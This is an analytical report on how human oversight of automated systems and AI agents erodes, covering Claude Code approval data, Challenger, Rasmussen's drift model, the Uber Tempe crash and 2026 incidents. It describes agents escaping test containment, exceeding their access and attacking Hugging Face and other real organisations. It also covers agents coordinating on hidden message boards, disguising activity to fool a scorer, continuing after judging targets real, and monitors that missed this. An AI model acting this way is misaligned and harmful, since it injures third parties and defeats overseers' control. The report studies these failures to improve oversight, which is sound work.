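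Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check, it found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Unlike the tester study, these sessions involved real projects. But the two sets of users may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm. The comparison shows that people approve harmful actions in real work, but it cannot show how much the automated check improved safety.

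### Complacency or a change of method

How often users approve prompts doesn't show whether they read them. Careful readers would also reach Claude Code's 97% approval rate if 97% of the prompts were harmless. Users rejected the agent's plans far more often, which could mean they concentrate their attention where they expect it to matter most.

By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off. Turning off prompts is a more deliberate choice than clicking through them, but it can also be a mistake if the user bases it on a short run of good results.

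As Claude Code users gain experience, they more often let the agent run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it in more of its turns. These trends could reflect complacency, if good results led people to stop checking individual actions and to interrupt mainly when something had obviously gone wrong. Users may instead have replaced approval with monitoring, which took less effort and still let them step in.

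Anthropic prefers the second explanation and has some evidence for it from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so these figures are weak evidence that people caught the important failures.

Anthropic also gives reasons for caution about the rise in interruptions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. New users start with manual approval as the default, so some of the later change may just be people choosing the settings they prefer. The unit of measurement also matters, because interruptions could rise per turn while falling per action if experienced users let the agent do more in each turn.

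Both explanations can be true of the same person. A developer may interrupt quickly when the agent is slow or edits the wrong file, yet overlook a dangerous command that resembles the previous fifty. A better test would plant harmless but recognisable faults in developers' own projects and count how many they stopped in time. It would also have to include less noticeable faults, such as a missing payment reminder.

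Agents can draw attention to some problems themselves. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help when the agent is unsure in the places where it is likely to fail. A user who relies on them would still miss errors the agent made without showing doubt.

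### When a clean record justifies less checking

A reviewer is complacent only if they check less than the risk justifies. It may be reasonable to stop checking an agent that has correctly changed the wording of 50 internal web pages, because anyone who sees a mistake can correct it in a minute. Continuing to check would take time from reviewing changes that could do more damage, which matters most when reviewers have more work than they can handle. But no realistic run of successes would justify leaving an agent unsupervised with a live customer database. In the example, where a failure cost $200,000, the agent would need nearly 20,000 clean runs before checking was no longer worth its cost.

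A clean record is useful only if later work resembles the work that produced it. An agent that has made 198 good changes to invoices may still mishandle refunds, which involve different code and different mistakes. Success can also lead people to assign harder work, so the record may come from easier tasks than the ones the agent now does. Anthropic's data on its business customers suggest that people are less involved in harder tasks. People appeared to be involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. Anthropic regards these figures as upper bounds because its method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

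The same problem arises when the task stays the same but the model changes. The product may keep its name and appearance when the model behind it is replaced, so the reviewer continues to trust a record that belongs to the old model. The new model probably shares many of the old one's strengths, so treating it as completely unknown would be too cautious, but the old record does not show which strengths have carried over.

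Checking every change again for a while costs little compared with a failure. In the example, checking the first 50 changes after an update would cost $250, an eighth of the cost of one failure. If the new model failed in 5% of changes, those checks would have about a 72% chance of finding at least one failure. A reviewer who had stopped checking would learn of a failure only if someone else noticed the harm.

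People may be slow to adjust even when they can see that a system has changed. In the flight simulator, Parasuraman and colleagues switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes, so the participants had to catch every fault themselves. Those who had worked with constant reliability began to detect more faults, but still detected fewer than those who had worked with varying reliability. The participants had 16 chances to notice a fault every ten minutes, but a reviewer may have far fewer. If an update made an agent omit payment reminders from one change in 50, a reviewer handling ten changes a day would have about one chance a week to notice, and would miss it if they had stopped opening the files.

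## How organisations cut safeguards after early success

A manager can conclude from a clean record that review is unnecessary, as does a reviewer who stops opening the files. Suppose the agent in the invoice example goes six months without a billing incident, and the head of engineering decides that its changes no longer need a person's approval. Even careful reviewers then stop receiving the changes until somebody reverses the decision, whereas a reviewer who has merely stopped reading can start again the next day.

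The manager also has less information, because a report of zero incidents doesn't show how many faults the reviewers caught before release. The record reflects the combined work of the agent and its reviewers, so it is weak evidence of how the agent would perform without them.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced this term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986. Rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, hot gas escaped, the shuttle broke apart, and all seven people aboard died. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) notes that some people at NASA and its contractors already knew the rings could fail.

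Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers mostly followed their own procedures. The joint was designed on the assumption that hot gas would not reach the O-rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it eroded one. Engineers recorded the damage as a problem and studied it. They judged that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, and that a second ring would hold if the first failed, so they accepted the risk. The next flight came back safely, which seemed to confirm their judgment. They then compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design, and each time worse damage did no harm, they accepted more. By the night before the launch, when engineers at the booster's manufacturer objected to launching in the forecast cold, O-ring damage had been accepted in official reviews for years.

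A rule that two people must approve every billing change an agent makes could erode in the same way. In August, a reviewer is on holiday, so a small change goes out with one approval. Nothing goes wrong, and the team records the exception as low risk. By December, one approval is normal for small changes, and somebody proposes it for larger ones. Nobody has checked which errors the second reviewer used to catch, even though the team has followed its process throughout.

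### Drift towards the boundary of safe operation

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how work can become unsafe even if no one sees a warning sign and explains it away. Jens Rasmussen had studied industrial accidents for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. In his model, people have some freedom in how they do a job, within three limits. If the work costs too much, the company fails. If it takes too much effort, people can't or won't do it. Beyond the third limit, the work is no longer safe.

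Managers push to keep costs down, and staff look for ways to do the work with less effort. Both pressures move the work towards the safety limit. People try small variations in how they work every day, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules, and they tend to keep the ones that save money or effort. A safety campaign counters these pressures, but only while it lasts.

Backup safeguards can hide this movement. When several defences protect against the same accident, someone can weaken one without visible effect because the others still work. The danger depends on what other people have done to the remaining defences, which that person may not know. Rasmussen illustrated this with the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram includes added equipment, excess passenger numbers, time pressure from operations management and a changed docking procedure. These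 decisions came from different parts of the operation, and the people making them could not easily see their combined effect.

In the invoice example, a manager might double the number of changes each reviewer handles while the platform team gives the agent a broader access token to save time on requests. Another team might keep backups for less time. Each decision is reasonable if the other two safeguards hold.

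Rasmussen concluded that removing the immediate cause of an accident often achieves little, because another ordinary variation would have triggered it later. He based this partly on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, so his examples all ended badly. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the model into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift. This shows that the account is consistent and that pressures of this kind can produce drift, but not how strong those pressures are in a real company.

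### Checking for either process before an accident

If Vaughan's account is right, a limit will loosen after people exceed it without harm. A company can check for this by keeping a record of the original rule and of every exception, with the reason for it. The record supports her account if the team relaxes the rule when its only new evidence is that nothing went wrong, but not if the team returns to the original rule after each exception or relaxes it only after testing what the safeguard catches.

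Rasmussen's model predicts that oversight will weaken even when nobody breaks a rule. Reviewers would spend less time on each review and oversee more agents, and agents would get broader permissions. These changes should happen fastest in teams under the most pressure to cut costs or produce more. If none of them occurred at a company during a year of such pressure, the model would be wrong about that company.

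Neither measurement shows where the safety limit is. A fall in review time may be harmless if the agent has improved by more than the checks have declined. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen argued that a company in a competitive market needs visible indicators of where safe conditions end. In the 1997 paper, he reasoned that people can work close to a limit they can see, while a large unexplained margin tends to shrink under pressure.

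### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign legal blame. According to its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and ignored her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It also could not anticipate that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, so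 it never predicted her path correctly.

The car's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not just make it less severe. With about 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, leaving any hard braking to Vasquez, the operator.

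Video from inside the car shows she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including five of the last six seconds. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

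The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Her experience fits that explanation, since she had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's cars had travelled it about 50,000 times. But the investigators measured her gaze on only one trip and found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed her earlier videos, so nobody can tell whether she was attentive at first and relaxed after good results, or used her phone from the start.

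### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October, after fitting the cars with a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. Uber told the NTSB that this let it increase the number of test cars. Vasquez had begun her training as the second person and switched to the single-operator role on 25 October, less than five months before the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

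The NTSB found that cutting the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and removed a safeguard. A second person might have spotted Herzberg and also reminded the operator of their job. Cymek's experiments suggest that two people who share a monitoring task often do less than twice as well as one. But even without paying perfect attention, a colleague in the passenger seat could have noticed the operator looking at a phone for a third of the trip.

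Supervision could have partly replaced the second operator. Uber had installed a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found that 18 operators had broken the rule against using phones. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. They probably missed others, since they seldom checked without a complaint.

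More checking would have taken little effort. A supervisor who looked at ten random moments from Vasquez's driving that night would have had a 98% chance of seeing her look down at least once. One downward look would have proved nothing, because operators also had to use the tablet, but it would have been a reason to watch more. Such checks might have prevented the crash if she had behaved the same way on earlier shifts.

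The Volvo also had automatic emergency braking, which Uber's design turned off whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation was the manufacturer's own and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in independent tests on a closed course, the car also avoided a dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequency and set priorities for the brakes so that both systems could run together.

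Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test or explain how it would keep its operators attentive. California already required a permit, with conditions on operator training. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but other companies could still test in the state as Uber had when the NTSB reported in November 2019.

### What Uber removed and what it never had

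The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It said Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

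People often tell the crash as a story of vigilance declining after success, but most of the missing safeguards do not fit that description:

| Safeguard | What the NTSB's report shows | Decline or absence? |
|---|---|---|
| Second operator | Present until autumn 2017, then removed | Removed during testing |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Worked when a person drove; off when Uber's system drove | Disabled by design |
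| Hard braking by Uber's system to soften a crash | Excluded from the design | No sign that it ever existed |
| Regular review of operator videos | Cameras in place, recordings seldom checked | No sign of an earlier, stricter practice |
| Drug testing of operators | A written policy that managers applied sporadically | No sign of an earlier, stricter practice |
| Safety division and formal safety plan | None; the head of operations doubled as safety manager | Absent |
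| State review of test plans | None | Absent |

Only the removal of the second operator was clearly a cut to a safeguard, and the NTSB does not report that Uber cited a good safety record as a reason for it. The company wanted more cars on the road and had a tool that made the operator's work easier, which is close to the pressures in Rasmussen's model. Vaughan's account fits less well, because the closest example of an accepted deviation was phone use, and Uber punished the operators it caught. Uber may still have found its record reassuring, since another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode. There is no evidence of how much this influenced the decision to remove the second operator.

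Uber's record was too short to justify cutting the operators in each car from two to one. If all 50,000 trips covered the full 11.2-mile route, its cars had driven 560,000 miles on it. Having no deaths over that distance shows, with 95% confidence, only that the death rate was below one per 190,000 miles or so. The rate on American roads that year was a little over one per 100 million miles. Much of Uber's mileage probably also came from cars with two operators, so it was weak evidence of how safe the cars were with one.

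Boeing is a clearer case of a company using past success as an argument. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led it to suppress many safety activities for a new subsystem in the 737 MAX. It told regulators that the subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. After fatal crashes, the whole fleet was grounded for more than a year.

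### The company and the operator

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). The local county had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no further explanation (Jones Day, 2019). The attorney also referred Vasquez to the Tempe police for more investigation (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*).

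Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that her one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits this case only in part, because Vasquez had some control. She could have put the phone away, and an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death or made the crash less severe. But Uber controlled the number of operators, the video checks and the braking, and Arizona controlled the conditions for testing. A prosecutor has to show that a particular defendant committed a crime, while the NTSB asks what would have prevented the crash. The Yavapai letter gave no reasons, so it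 can't be read as a finding that Uber's decisions were sound.

Uber changed those decisions when it resumed testing in December 2018. It again used two people per car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also created a separate safety department. Uber had been running cars at up to 45 mph in five locations, but now drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

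### The evidence from AI agents

Public evidence of this pattern with AI agents is limited. A complete case would include a successful pilot, a decision to remove a safeguard because of that success, and then a measurable loss of oversight. The best-documented changes of 2025 and 2026 each show only part of this sequence.

The software firm that He and colleagues studied comes closest to cutting safeguards after early success, since human review declined there as output doubled. But the target of doubling output was set before the firm had any such results, so the decline looks more like an effect of Rasmussen's pressure to produce than of confidence after a good trial.

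GitHub lets its customers skip two human approvals. It justified letting them skip the first by saying that the approval causes delays, and did not cite a record of agents working safely. Administrators may well drop these approvals after a few months without problems, but there are no public figures on how many have done so or why.

When Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code, it had evidence that the human check was failing, because its paid testers had approved most of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked. The NTSB criticised Uber for turning off Volvo's braking without replacing everything that braking could do. By that standard, replacing a weak safeguard with a stronger one isn't a cut, provided the new one also covers what the old one caught. Anthropic's test supports the change for obvious dangers, but it is weaker evidence for actions that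 are harmful only because of information the user has and the check lacks.

Amazon, which made peer review mandatory after the December 2025 outage, is the main example of a company adding a safeguard back. No public evidence suggests that an earlier successful trial or the company's target for AI use had led it to relax peer review.

A successful pilot is weak grounds for removing reviewers. Pilots often involve simpler tasks, enthusiastic staff and reviewers who check closely because the system is new. If those reviewers caught the agent's mistakes, the good results were partly due to them. A company that wants to know how the agent would perform without reviewers has to count the mistakes they corrected.

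### Companies that cut checks without an accident

Rasmussen argued that because people never follow rules exactly, it is easy after an accident to find someone who broke one. The same objection applies to his own model and to Vaughan's, since investigators can find a relaxed safeguard behind almost any accident. Companies remove checks all the time, usually with no disaster and no inquiry, and some of those checks were a waste of effort.

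Suppose that 600 of 1,000 companies stop requiring a second reviewer and 400 keep the rule. If 1% of the first group and 0.5% of the second have a serious accident in a year, six companies that dropped the rule and two that kept it will have accidents. An investigator who studied only those eight accidents would find that three-quarters happened at companies that dropped the rule. But 60% of all the companies had dropped it, so they would have had about 60% of the accidents even if dropping it made no difference.

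In this example, 594 of the 600 companies that dropped the rule had no accident that year. They could cite this as proof that the second reviewer was unnecessary, even though dropping the rule had doubled their risk of an accident.

The objection therefore weakens any claim about how often cuts lead to accidents, which can't be determined from Challenger or Tempe. It applies less to a judgment about one decision if people could have made that judgment at the time. Before the crash, Uber knew that some operators used their phones and had cameras that could have shown how many, and at least one competitor kept two people in each car.

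The study by He and colleagues is useful here because the researchers did not choose the firm for having had a disaster. The firm's revert rate did not rise, which is some evidence against the assumption that every cut to safeguards moves a firm closer to an accident, though it can't rule out faults that are slow to appear.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubled risk in the example by comparing accident rates, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 companies in each group for a year. A single company can learn much sooner by measuring something more common than accidents, such as the number of faults its reviewers catch in a month, but it loses that measure if it cuts the reviewers.

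## Why warnings do not lead to a stop

A warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. In the invoice example, suppose a support worker hears three complaints in a week about payment reminders going to old addresses. The worker has to suspect that the agent's change caused all three, although each could be a customer's own mistake. They then have to tell someone who can suspend the agent, and that person has to suspend it even though this delays other billing work.

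A warning leads to a stop only if someone notices the signal, understands it and gets it to a person with authority, and that person then stops the system. Passi and Singh's four conditions describe what one overseer needs. But in a large company, the person who sees the signal may have no power to stop the system, so the decision falls to someone who sees only what others pass on.

Even a fairly reliable chain of four steps will often fail. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, a warning leads to a stop 41% of the time. Perfect detection would raise this only to 51%, because the other three steps could still fail. People also have to complete all four steps before the agent does the damage.

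In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had attacked real organisations during tests. These tests differ from ordinary business use because the companies turn off some safeguards to measure what a model can do. But two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, published enough dates and details to compare what people could have noticed with how those people responded.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

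Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its live systems and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, on an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents got past containment by exploiting weaknesses in software they had permission to use.

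In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. It gives this account of what people at the company knew:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | Who could have stopped the agents | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Not stated | Agents kept using both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised on whether to stop; the report names no final decision-maker | They advised that the run need not stop |
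| 4–7 July | A shared service failed under heavy use by agents, and responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | Incident responders and their leaders | They took the service offline and fixed it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Nobody had recognised that agents were online again and attacking Hugging Face | The same people, if they had known | The attack continued |
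| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | The same people, if they had made the connection | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to ExploitGym, and responders then found stolen Hugging Face credentials | Incident responders | They stopped the runs and told Hugging Face |

Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a warning sign and failing to act on one are different failures that need different remedies.

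The first warning came in late May, 46 days before the break-in, when one internal team at OpenAI saw that the company's models were reaching the open internet. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported that OpenAI knew at the time, but OpenAI's own report does not say which team saw it, whether that team told anyone, or whether it could have stopped the work. The warning may have failed because the team did not grasp its importance or because it never reached anyone with authority.

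OpenAI found no evidence that the agents' use of Hugging Face on 26 May was connected to the July attack. But leaving the message board and internet access in place still did harm, because the research model was in training at the time and, unlike a finished product, a model in training can learn from a fault that is left unfixed. OpenAI says that agents trained during this period devised a new message board on 8 July. It also found that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools failed, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run.

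On 27 June, responders identified the test behind the alert and saw that agents were using the message board, but on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain their reasoning. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about suspicious network activity may have looked like a sign that the test was working. If staff had seen similar behaviour many times without harm, this would be normalisation of deviance, but the report contains no evidence that they had.

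### A stop that lasted two days

On 5 July, the responders to the outage took the damaged service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening an incident. They also blocked the weakness the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker.

But they repaired the software without dealing with the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Staff had connected the board to ExploitGym only eight days earlier. Had the leaders known this history, they could have seen that the agents repeatedly looked for ways around their limits and shared what they found, instead of seeing only a faulty service to fix.

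Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what that person had to check first. Its plan for future incidents includes clarifying who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it, so probably neither responsibility was clear enough in July.

After the restart, OpenAI still had about three days to stop the agents before they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about five a minute. A person could not have judged each action but could have stopped the whole run.

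Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the attack. The discovery followed a 19 July alert from a monitoring tool that had detected agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, not from an alert about the Hugging Face break-in. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

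On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its break-in, so the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. Shutting down the research model took several more days. OpenAI had reported that all activity involving that family of models was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and stopped another, little-used version. Even someone with full authority to stop a system needs a complete list of where it is running.

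### Executives who had heard the concern

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a republished New York Times report, says that two employees emailed senior executives months before the incident to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

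The New York Times saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously and the article does not name the executives who replied. It reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

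This warning was about missing monitoring and did not identify a particular run to stop. The executives may have thought that the employees had a point but that the risk was small enough for monitoring to wait. A better alarm would not have helped here, because people with authority had already heard the concern and put the release date first. In Rasmussen's model, this is pressure to produce, and in this case it came from the people who could have resisted it.

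### What "rogue" leaves out

News reports often described the agents as having gone rogue, which is accurate in that nobody at OpenAI told them to attack Hugging Face. But this description omits people's decisions to run powerful models without the usual safeguards, give many test runs the same credential, let the run continue on 27 June and restart testing in July.

Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, calls the incident "a failure of oversight, in the sense of a total lack of oversight". This description, written before OpenAI published its timeline, goes too far, because a monitoring tool raised an alarm in June and staff investigated. His criticism is stronger for the days of the attack. He quotes the journalist Harry Booth, who reported that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default.

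Talk of rogue agents can create a moral crumple zone in reverse, where people blame the technology for managers' decisions. In its report, OpenAI attributes the incident partly to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible test tasks and unusually persistent models, but also concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The agents' behaviour is part of the explanation. An ordinary program that cannot complete a task returns an error, but these agents looked for another way and recruited one another. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. Better training might have made the attack less likely, but a decision to stop in June would have interrupted it whatever the agents had learned.

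### What outside investigators could establish

METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

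According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI instead describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. METR found that they could already produce the expected answers within hours of finding one another, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents had made small parts of their activity look different from what they had done.

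Those efforts were aimed mostly at the scorer. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs available to its own monitors, and it found little evidence that agents tried to deceive human reviewers. Someone reading the logs could therefore have found plenty of warning signs. But the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, too many for one person to read in that time. At ten seconds each, six hours a day, reading them all would take 32 working days. METR's investigators handed much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

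METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth around $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted. The report's narrow scope is a more serious limit, because METR looked mainly at 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies.

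The account of who knew what in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the company's report for leaving out its employees' reasoning. To find out why the run continued on 27 June, an investigator would have to ask the staff what they believed was happening, what they would have lost by stopping, and whether they knew about the May observation.

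### Making a pause the default

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions, which had previously focused mainly on agents its staff used for coding. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page people at any hour who can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds.

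Under a rule that favours pausing, staff have to justify continuing a test rather than pausing it. Suppose that pausing costs $20,000 and a break-in at another company costs $5 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 0.4%. A person on call in the middle of the night can hardly tell a chance of 0.2% from one of 2%, but the cost of pausing is immediate and obvious. The rule lets them pause without having to predict a disaster.

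The rule might still have let the June run continue. Responders knew the network activity was real, but they could have called the alert false if they thought such activity was normal in a hacking test. The rule therefore depends on a definition of unacceptable behaviour that still applies when the agent's task is to attack something. OpenAI said in August that it was developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

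OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of attack. The claim also covers only the alert, and an alert in June had already failed to lead to a stop.

By November, the company had greatly expanded its monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves to the next stage and monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools. It also describes pauses in internal training and the decision to hold back the GPT-6.1 Astra model. The pauses and that decision show that the company can stop its own work, but not how quickly on-call staff could stop a run after an ambiguous alert.

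### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's failure came at an earlier step, because nobody noticed the signals. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity tests for agents that had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found possible cases on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The earliest dated from April.

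In August, while collecting records for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set that its first search had overlooked. These records included a fourth incident, an attack from January 2026 that came before the other three and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further incidents as severe.

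In all four incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Its task was to find a hidden piece of information on another machine, and it treated real systems as part of the exercise. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a person or an automated monitor to intervene. The records also contained obvious warnings. In all four runs of one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real, and continued. An internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run, the model usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other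 organisations' systems after it could not abort its task.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of records afterwards. Sampling is poorly suited to finding harm this rare, since the first three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs. A random check of 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a check of 10% about a 47% chance. Even if the sample had included one, the reviewer would have had to recognise that the target was real.

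That second step is hard for software too. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old records, the monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour, but those that review a model's reasoning after a run missed the malicious package because the model had argued persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its situation can make the same mistake as the agent.

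Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it wrote that they were closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' behaviour, and that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. After more tests, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said. A company that acted only on the first explanation would have closed the internet connection without changing the models.

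### Whose job it was to check the connection

Irregular, an outside company, built the test environments. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and says neither knew about it until the July review. It lists measures that either or both could have taken, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and reading more of the records. It does not say which company was responsible for checking the configuration.

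This is the problem of many hands with only two parties. Each could have assumed that the other had closed the connection, and the assumption was then passed on to Claude as a false statement that it had no internet access. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as though it alone were responsible. That gives the company a reason to act, but does not establish what Irregular had agreed to do.

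Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The organisations should check the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close human supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. They should monitor each run live and end it if the agent leaves the permitted area. Instructions should forbid internet access rather than claim that there is none, so that the ban still applies if the agent finds a connection.

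DT Next reports that Google and Meta also disclosed that their AI systems had escaped test environments and attacked other computer systems without the companies' knowledge. Several companies therefore lacked people or software that would notice in time, which makes it harder to blame the failure on one careless team. The companies may still have failed for different reasons.

### Alerts that people dismiss

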